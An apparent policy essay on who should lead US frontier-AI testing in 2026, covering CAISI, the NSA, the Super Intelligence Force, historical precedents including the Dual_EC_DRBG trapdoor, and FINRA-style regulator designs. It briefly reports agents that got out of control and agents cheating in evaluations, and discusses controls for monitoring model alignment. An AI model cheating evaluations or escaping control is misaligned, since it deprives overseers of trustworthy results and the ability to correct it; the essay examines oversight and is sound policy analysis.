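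On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling would let the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

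Whoever wins, the case is a reason not to let a major customer run the exchange of information. A coordination body should want to hear when a developer considers its model too unreliable for a certain use. Anthropic said this during contract negotiations, to a department that wanted the model for that use and could blacklist the company. The Pentagon's defenders can fairly reply that Anthropic was also trying to set terms. But a company will find it hard to keep its warnings separate from its bargaining position when the same officials receive both.

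Civilian leadership would have solved only part of this, because the president's order applied to civilian agencies too. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of the company. A separate testing agency can keep a department's commercial dispute from affecting the tests, but it has little protection if the president joins the dispute.

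### Atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

After the Second World War, Congress faced a similar choice about who should take over the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb. War Department lawyers drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on October 3, 1945. The bill proposed a part-time commission of nine members and a powerful administrator, and allowed serving military officers to hold these posts. It would have given the commission sweeping control over nuclear research and set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. May's committee initially held just one day of hearings on the bill.

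Some of the project's most famous physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, supported the bill at first because they wanted a law quickly. Many of their younger colleagues in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were appalled because they feared the Army would run peacetime science as it had run the wartime project. They went to Washington to lobby against the bill, and their local groups joined in what soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which now objects to the NSA's double role. President Truman dropped his support for the bill.

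In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative with five full-time civilian commissioners and generous rules for sharing basic science. Then, in February 1946, the public learned that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring seeking atomic secrets. McMahon's committee kept the civilian commission but gave the armed forces a liaison committee with a right to be consulted. It also replaced the section on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control". The new section created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Such data was secret from the moment it existed until the commission released it, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. The maximum penalty was death for anyone who disclosed it with intent to harm the United States.

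Truman signed the act on August 1, 1946, and the commission took over at the start of 1947. The act immediately ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

The scientists therefore got civilian leadership, but much less openness than they had argued for. Civilian control still mattered in practice, since in 1948 Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs. But a civilian body can develop its own conflicts of interest. The commission spent much of its effort on producing weapons, and it later both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split these jobs in 1974.

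The comparison with AI is limited because in 1946 the government owned the factories, the fissionable material and nearly all of the knowledge, so the commission did not have to persuade a private company to give it access to weapons. The episode is good evidence that a legislature can decide who leads separately from what stays secret, and that it should decide both, but it offers little evidence about how to win a developer's cooperation.

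### Computer security since 1987

The second precedent is closer because it involves the same two agencies. In September 1984, President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of government computer systems, including some that held sensitive but unclassified information. In 1986, another policy broadened the definition of "sensitive", and officials visited commercial database companies to ask who was using their services. Companies, librarians and members of Congress objected to a military intelligence agency involving itself with unclassified information.

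Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which on paper clearly divided responsibility between a civilian agency and the NSA. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, would write security standards for federal computers that held sensitive unclassified information. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and was to give the bureau technical advice.

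In practice, NIST had few cryptographers and the NSA had many. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum creating a joint working group with three members from each. Critics in Congress thought the memorandum gave back much of the influence that the act had taken from the NSA. The digital signature standard that NIST proposed in 1991 used an algorithm from the NSA.

The most serious case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that NIST included in its recommendations in 2006. Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess. This generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the result.

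The generator stores a secret number s. To produce random bits, it calculates sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate. To update its secret, it calculates sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as the next s. This is safe as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related.

Suppose someone chose the points in a way that let them know a number d such that P = dQ. After seeing some output, that person can recover the point sQ by trying all the possible values of the 16 missing bits, about 65,000 in total. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret, so the attacker can predict all its later output.

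NIST's document listed P and Q without showing where they came from. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, publicly pointed out that whoever had chosen them might know d. NIST left the method in place. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST quickly advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew its recommendation in 2014. The design and the leaked documents are strong evidence of a deliberate trapdoor, although nobody outside the NSA has shown that they know d for the published points.

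The law had put NIST, a civilian agency, in charge, but NIST could not adequately check what its adviser, the NSA, gave it. A panel that reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 advised it to hire more cryptographers and make its own decisions about the NSA's advice. Civilian ownership did help in one respect, because NIST had published the algorithm and two outsiders were able to find the problem. No one acted on it for another six years, until after a leak.

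The NSA's help is not always harmful. In the 1970s it influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and many people suspected a trapdoor. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered that the standard's unexplained substitution tables were unusually resistant to a method of attack that the public had not known about. But the NSA had also favored a key short enough to make brute-force guessing easier. For years, outsiders could not tell which parts of the standard the agency had strengthened and which it had weakened.

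### A civilian lead with classified testing elsewhere

These considerations point to a mixed design: a civilian agency leads, and specialist agencies run the tests that require classified information. The civilian agency would sign the agreement with the developer, get access to the model, set the timetable and run the unclassified tests. The NSA might then test the model's hacking skills against methods that hostile states are using, while the Energy Department's laboratories question it about nuclear weapons. Each would return a graded result and say how confident it was. The civilian agency would combine the results, tell the developer what to fix, and publish what it could.

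*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, would give an enlarged CAISI its own modest but highly secure computing cluster, and formal access to secure rooms and computers at the Energy and Defense Departments for top-secret work. Britain's civilian institute, UK AISI, also has ties to security agencies. It works with the country's cybersecurity agency, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025.

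The Dual_EC case suggests that this design is most likely to fail when the NSA reports that a model is safe, or too dangerous to release, and the center cannot examine the reasons. The NSA is then making the decision, even if the center is formally in charge. The center therefore needs some staff with security clearances who can read the test questions, watch the tests and repeat a few of them. These staff need to know enough to notice a bad assessment, but they don't need to match the NSA's expertise in every field.

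Classifying a test can also lead officials to classify everything based on it. If a one-page summary for the developer relies partly on a classified result, a cautious official may classify the whole page and keep it from the company.

Specialist agencies also have other work. The people who know most about foreign hacking will be busiest during a foreign hacking campaign, which may be just when a new model needs testing. The center's head cannot order them to put the test first, but someone in the White House can. Even this design therefore needs political support from the White House, and if that support is weak, the center's tests will have to wait.

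An agency that receives a model for testing may want to keep using it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, while the government was still defending its ban on the company in court. The agreement with a developer should therefore say that a copy supplied for testing can't be used for anything else, and the center should be able to check the access logs. Otherwise a company may reasonably assume that whenever it submits a model for safety testing, an intelligence agency will also get to try it for free.

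Finally, developers may bypass CAISI. If the Pentagon is a large customer and the NSA decides which models are covered, a company has good reasons to deal with them directly and just send CAISI a copy of the paperwork. A civilian agency can lead only if the other agencies refer developers back to it, and the NSA has little reason to do that unless the president or Congress tells it to.

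## How the lead moved in the United States, 2023 to 2026

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made a civilian institute the main contact for AI developers and told other agencies, including the NSA, to send it their test results. Two years later, the agencies no longer had to send those results. The institute, by then under its third name, was still the main contact on paper, but the NSA's director was deciding which models the government's early-access scheme covered, the Director of National Intelligence was running a new task force on AI, and White House officials were taking charge of the institute's senior staff. Presidents and their appointees made all of these changes without a vote in Congress.

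### The division of labor in 2024

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute could not compel companies to do anything. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let it test their major models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and UK AISI had jointly tested one new model from each company.

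The White House memorandum of October 24, 2024 fitted this small laboratory into the rest of the government. It divided the tests by subject and by secrecy:

| Subject of the test | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The institute | The NSA, in coordination with the institute |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The institute | No lead agency; the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute had to draw up a plan |
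| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The Energy Department | The Energy Department |
| Models that act on their own | The institute | No agency named |
| Whether a model suits an agency's own national security work | That agency | That agency |

The memorandum also specified how test results would reach developers. If NSA testers had found that an unreleased model could break into a power company's network, they would have had to share the result with the institute within 30 days of finishing the test. The institute would then have told the developer and recommended a remedy, as it would have for problems found by any other agency. This arrangement was close to the mixed design, in which a civilian agency leads and specialists run the secret tests, and the United States has not come closer to it since.

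It had some weaknesses. A result that took the full thirty days could have arrived after a model's launch, since the longest head start that the 2026 executive order later offered the government was also thirty days. Rules protecting classified information overrode the duty to share, so the NSA could have withheld the details that made a finding useful. Each agency also tested models for its own use, so a company that sold to the Pentagon would still have dealt with a second group of government testers with different interests.

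The memorandum also came late in Biden's term. The NSA had 120 days to prepare to run rapid classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. The Energy Department had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear risks, and then had to finish its first examination of a model within 30 days of receiving it, including versions that testers had modified to make them more capable. The institute's first annual report to the president was due after 270 days. All these deadlines fell after January 20, 2025, when Donald Trump took office and revoked the 2023 executive order the memorandum built on.

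### A new name and mission in June 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety." He complained that national security had too often served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The center's tasks have changed little since then, apart from the later switch to "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, and much of the list, including the unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, is similar to the institute's early work.

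However, the new list drops some of the work assigned in Biden's 2024 memorandum. It doesn't mention risks to privacy, free expression or civil rights, which the center was to test where appropriate. It also leaves out models that act on their own, although its wording ("such as") allows the center to study them. That omission looks worse now than in 2025, because ABC News links the public's growing anxiety about AI to reports of agents that got out of control. The center's research blog has nonetheless covered how agents cheat in evaluations.

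The additions mostly concern foreign competition. The center now compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last task is awkward for a testing laboratory, which is supposed to have no stake in whether the products it examines do well. Still, the renamed center stayed in the same department and kept roughly the same technical work. The struggle over who would lead it started the following spring.

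### Two directors and the executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. According to ABC News, the head of NIST is also the center's acting director, so someone who manages thousands of other employees also has to represent the center in arguments with the NSA and the Treasury.

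At about the same time, Lutnick seems to have asked two White House officials to manage the center jointly: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from a report by the news website The Information. The report appeared on October 12 and dated the request to six months earlier, but it does not make clear whether that was before or after the director's dismissal.

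The account comes from one unnamed senior official at the Commerce Department. The department was losing control of CAISI and had some reason to say that its secretary offered to share it, so I would treat the word "invited" with a little caution. But Cairncross did act as if he had authority over CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, names him among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

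Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week before that report. The order let companies give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release, whereas an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90. In 2024 the NSA's classified tests had supplemented the civilian institute's work, but under the order the NSA's test came first, and the rest of the scheme applied only to models the NSA's director selected.

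Officials disagreed about whether this was necessary. The *Journal* called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Gizmodo, but some people in the administration thought it assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The case for the order is that the danger had changed. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how good AI was becoming at finding software flaws. That is a good reason to have the NSA test such models, but a weaker reason to let the agency decide which models count, since the 2024 memorandum had already given it the tests without that power. Selecting models by hacking skill also doesn't account for biological risks, which worried officials too.

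CAISI could still test models, but it lost its influence over which ones received the government's attention, and it had no permanent director who could try to regain it. The *Journal*'s sources expected CAISI to go on evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, and in October Reuters still described it as part of the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

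### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, the day of the voluntary accord with AI companies, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). This presumably explains the center's third name. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent are also members.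 Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first "AI czar" until March, advise the Force from outside the government. However, Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, counts Sacks as a member. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Neither list includes Lutnick or anyone from CAISI. The omission is striking because Commerce houses CAISI, the government's main AI testing center, and also controls exports of AI technology. The White House may simply have expected Kratsios and Cairncross to represent the center. But if the members disagree about what a test result means, they may have to settle it without anyone who ran the test.

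Clayton, the head of the intelligence community, chairs the Force, so it is not civilian-led. The Senate had confirmed him only in July. He had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires listed companies to disclose bad news, so he may know more about making companies report things than about espionage. His office still matters more than his background, because his successor probably won't share that background.

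The charter directs the Force to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" and warns against overregulation and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton rejected the idea in a television interview and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Riley. A testing center sometimes has to recommend a delay, and would now make that recommendation to someone who has publicly argued against delays.

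The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted the charter, which started a 120-day period for completing its report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is due around February 12, 2027, and the Force had not published it by early December. It is meant to cover the risks and opportunities of AI, the federal government's responsibility for them, and how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers are to follow. The president wants the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press.

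At the same meeting, the members commissioned a separate study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study covers three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". CAISI already evaluates models in the first two. An outside panel can take a broader view than a laboratory, and it may well ask CAISI for its results. But when the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the center, the White House replied with a general statement about the Force and the council's study, according to the AP's report on ABC News.

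The first practical tasks also went to people outside Commerce. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the September accord, while Michael would build the system companies would use to give early warning of breaches and other problems. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

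Michael's assignment is the most questionable of these. He wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, which is still fighting the Pentagon in court. The company will now have to send warnings about its own models through a system he designs. He may design it fairly, and the Pentagon has the secure networks that such a system needs, but a cautious company lawyer would still review every report with extra care before sending it.

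### The plan to move CAISI's officials

The bigger news in the October 12 report on Lutnick's invitation was that, according to a White House official, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name them, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. Three people would be at least a tenth of CAISI's small staff and a much larger share of its decision-makers.

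On November 8, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News cited two former government officials who said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

These reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages, or the White House may have dropped a formal transfer and settled for an informal one. One report relies on a serving White House official and the other on former officials. Because these sources agree that the center's leaders now look to the White House for direction, the general shift is fairly certain. The details are much less certain because the administration has published no order or agreement that shows who supervises whom.

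Cairncross left in November, and Clayton, the chief of intelligence, was due to run his office for a time. If the plan went ahead as The Information described it and Clayton took over all of Cairncross's duties, he became one of two supervisors of the civilian testing center. Nobody has reported that the administration intended this.

The White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and said these had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. This reasoning has some merit. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the June order against Anthropic, and an official who works near the decision-makers is more likely to be heard. Frontier AI is also a small part of the Commerce Department's work.

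But the White House caused some of the trouble. It removed the center's director and issued an order that some of its own officials thought duplicated the center's work. If staff at Commerce and the White House struggled to work together in the months that followed, a new reporting line addresses only part of the cause. A permanent director with direct access to Wiles might have solved the same problem without moving the center's staff.

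The critics' fear that officials would soften the center's findings is harder to judge. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts carry out policy. No one has produced a case of the White House changing a CAISI result. Changing a result is also the least likely form of influence, because a scientist who noticed might resign or talk to a reporter. Officials could more easily leave an inconvenient model until last, or keep asking for more tests until the release date has passed. To outsiders, such choices look like ordinary management, particularly when the center publishes little to compare them with.

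An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect. If Kratsios had formal authority over the center, Congress could ask him why the center had not tested a particular model. Without that authority, he can refer the question to Commerce, and the acting director can truthfully say that nobody gave an order.

### The published mandate and the reported practice

NIST's list of tasks is still the official account of the center's work, but it only partly matches reports from late 2026.

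It fits the technical work best. The center evaluates models, and it published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after the reported halt to publication. That assessment falls under the part of the mandate that covers adversaries' systems. The halt therefore had at least one exception, though one example cannot prove that the administration allows publication when the model is Chinese.

These arrangements fit poorly with the center's role as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model might now approach CAISI, the NSA, Michael's reporting system or the working group on the accord. The Force's leaders had also written to AI companies before their first meeting, warning about late notification of incidents. Each contact may be sensible on its own, but together they recreate the situation the 2024 memorandum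 tried to prevent, in which a company has to guess which agency to call or can choose the one it likes best.

The reported plan and NIST's account differ more plainly on lines of authority. Under the plan, the offices of Kratsios and the National Cyber Director supervise the center's senior officials. NIST lists Kratsios's office among the bodies the center coordinates with, alongside the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies, and doesn't mention the National Cyber Director.

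Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute would have told a company about a serious danger even if another agency had discovered it. NIST's current list contains no such rule. The White House's testing framework may contain a replacement, but it is unpublished, so the public cannot tell who would contact the company if the NSA and CAISI reached different conclusions about the same model.

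## Choosing a legal form, a budget and safeguards for independence

Presidents and their appointees could create, rename and redirect CAISI without asking Congress because no statute establishes it. A law would make such changes harder, but lawmakers would first have to decide what kind of organization they want. Some of the options don't require a law.

### Five forms compared

| Form | Who pays | Who appoints the leaders | What it can compel | Who can sue |
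|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pact, such as the White House accord | Each company, for its own controls and auditor | Each company's board | Nothing | Almost nobody, unless a company misleads customers or investors |
| Agency working by agreement, such as CAISI | Taxpayers, through yearly appropriations | The administration | Only what a company has agreed to | Few people have grounds, because the agency issues no orders |
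| Agency with statutory powers, such as the EU AI Office | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | The government, sometimes with the legislature's consent | Whatever the statute lists, such as documents, access and fines | Companies that object to an order |
| Industry-funded self-regulatory organization, such as FINRA | Members | Members elect some of the board, which appoints the rest | Members must obey its rules or leave the business | Members, usually after the supervising agency has reviewed their case |
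| Information-sharing center run by members | Members | Members | Nothing beyond the membership contract | Members, over the contract; rivals and competition authorities, if the sharing looks like collusion |

Suppose tests suggest that a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks, and its developer wants to release it anyway. Under the accord, the company's auditor would report the risk to a committee of the company's own board. CAISI could advise against the release if the company had given it the model. The EU AI Office could order the company to reduce the risk and fine it for refusing. A self-regulatory organization could find the company in breach of its rules, and the company could appeal. A member-run center could warn its other members, but only if the company had told it about the risk.

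The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a center of this last kind. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks to the center, which would pass on the warnings. That would be useful after an attack, but these members know nothing about models that developers haven't released. A center for developers would raise antitrust concerns instead, because competitors who discuss when to release a product may break the law. OpenAI has asked for legal certainty that developers may work together on safety.

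None of these legal forms gives people harmed by a model a claim against the developer. Such claims depend on ordinary liability law, but the legal form can affect which defenses a developer can raise. If a company could use a passed test as proof that it took reasonable care, the testing body would in effect be deciding lawsuits. Both OpenAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) oppose a general immunity for companies that comply.

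### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements in law and the quickest to agree on. It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
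2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This closely resembles how listed companies check their accounts. But the law requires listed companies to be audited, and a public body sets the audit standards and inspects the auditors. The AI companies only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now an "independent audit" can mean whatever a company and its auditor decide. The reports also go no further than the board, and none of the four layers includes reporting to the government. This makes the accord a poor way to coordinate with the government unless the Super Intelligence Force's working group adds a reporting channel.

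President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations.

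The accord may have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about safety audits might count as deception. But the commission's head, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and he would be suing companies that the president has told to regulate themselves.

The best thing about the accord is its membership. It includes Meta, which had received a D+ from the Future of Life Institute for information sharing a few months earlier. The patchy record of the 2023 voluntary commitments is less encouraging.

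### How FINRA works

Many people in the industry would prefer a self-regulatory organization. This is a private body that sets and enforces rules for its members, funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licensing professionals and resolving disputes. Member fees pay for this work.

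FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels has to leave that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. To adopt a new rule, FINRA sends a draft to the SEC, which usually invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

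Enforcement follows a similar path. If FINRA's examiners find that a broker sold risky bonds to a retired customer who had asked for safe investments, the broker can settle or request a hearing before a FINRA panel, which may impose a fine, a suspension or a permanent ban from the industry. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The customer generally can't sue FINRA for missing such a sale, because courts have granted such bodies immunity for their regulatory work. If a similar body for AI had the same immunity, people harmed by a model it had wrongly cleared would have to seek compensation from the developer.

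FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Congress has used the same basic design for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing, on the theory that people in these industries can write technical rules faster and better than civil servants.

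For AI, the most practical attraction of a private body is pay. Thomas puts the benchmark for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, roughly five times the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. A private body can pay that if its members agree.

### The plans of Hassabis, Google and Bessent

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body under federal oversight in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and the industry would provide most of the body's funding. The body would develop tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

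Developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States. Developers would initially advise on the tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them private so that companies could not train for them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This would be hard under current law without an antitrust exemption, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

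Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of the year. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among his supporters. Such support makes a body easier to set up, but it may also mean that these companies expect it to be fairly undemanding.

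Google had published its own version, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), in June. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department might supervise the FARO. Unlike Hassabis, who would start by testing models, Google would start by auditing developers' procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance once a year. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted suitable standards.

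Google's proposed protections for audited companies are generous. Auditors would receive a standard, predefined set of documents, and a company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finished the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Limiting the documents protects trade secrets, but auditors might never see an engineer's email warning that a test was botched. Annual audits are also slow for a company that may release several models in a year.

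In July, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a third plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger part in setting safety standards, because banks worry about AI-assisted hacking. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what it would test, or what the SEC would do. Two months later, the White House obtained the voluntary accord, which gives industry the role it has in the FINRA model but has no compulsory membership or supervising agency.

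### Capture, supervision and delegated power

An industry that funds its own regulator may gain influence over it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. They doubt that a majority of public governors is enough to protect the regulator's independence, because those governors' interests can change over time.

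Large developers could also capture such a body at the expense of smaller ones. They could write rules that they already follow but that would be expensive for a startup to meet, or set the membership boundary to suit themselves. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency decide who has to join. Members would elect the industry governors instead of each company getting a seat, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need a majority among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, so neither group could fill the board with its allies.

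Thomas also expects rivals to hold each other to the rules, since every rule burdens some companies more than others and somebody will always want it enforced. This is convincing for a rule that hurts one company, but less so when all developers have the same interest. For example, no developer gains much by demanding that rivals reveal more about the models they use internally, because it would then have to do the same.

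Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the funding by task. Only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This protects independence better than choosing governors carefully, but someone has to find the neutral money. It also addresses a subtler kind of influence that no conflict-of-interest rule would prevent. The *Tech Policy Press* article *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

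The supervising agency needs enough expertise to tell when its self-regulatory organization is wrong. The SEC has more experience supervising such bodies than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's hacking or biological capabilities. Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC and would understand the relationship well, but he could not provide the biological expertise the SEC lacks.

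Thomas chooses CAISI as the supervisor because he finds problems with every other candidate. The Energy Department has little regulatory culture, for example, and a new agency could take years to set up. CAISI's evaluators and the staff who deal with other agencies would form the core of the supervisor, which would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. NIST would keep the work on standards and foreign models. So even the leading detailed case for a private regulator depends on a stronger CAISI, because otherwise the government office overseeing the private body could not follow the work of its engineers, who would be paid $1 million a year.

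The third objection is constitutional. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private organization the power to make binding rules unless a government agency keeps control of them. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against a private horse racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could reject its rules but not properly change them. Congress gave the commission wider powers a few weeks later. In 2024, another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

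For an AI body, this means the supervisor would have to approve every rule and probably be able to edit it, and the body could not make the final decision on punishment. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. To keep a politically motivated supervisor from taking over, he would limit the subjects it could edit and require it to give reasons that a court could review. These problems hardly arise until a scheme stops being voluntary and passing a test becomes a condition of selling a model, as in the second stage of Hassabis's plan.

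Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency most of the same advantages, but says that in practice it never does. That slightly overstates the case, because Congress has combined industry funding with public control in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The Office is a government agency that supervises national banks, is funded by fees from them, and pays its staff above the normal federal scale, though it doesn't pay anyone $1 million.

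### Designs built around a government agency

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would keep the work in government. Congress would make CAISI permanent, and CAISI's director would report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to put the most capable models through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

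This combination is demanding because a company that ignored a serious warning would have to say so in public, where customers, insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers could read it. Publicity has less effect on a company when its customers don't care or its competitors are all releasing models too. It also works only if CAISI is free to publish its findings.

ARI's August framework goes further by having the government set binding safety standards and use its own examiners to check whether each developer meets them. The standards could never allow lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. The framework is modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision teams at the largest banks. Private verifiers could join later, but only the government could accredit them or impose a penalty. The designated senior officials could also stop a dangerous activity immediately, but the stop would end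 after 72 hours unless they went to court.

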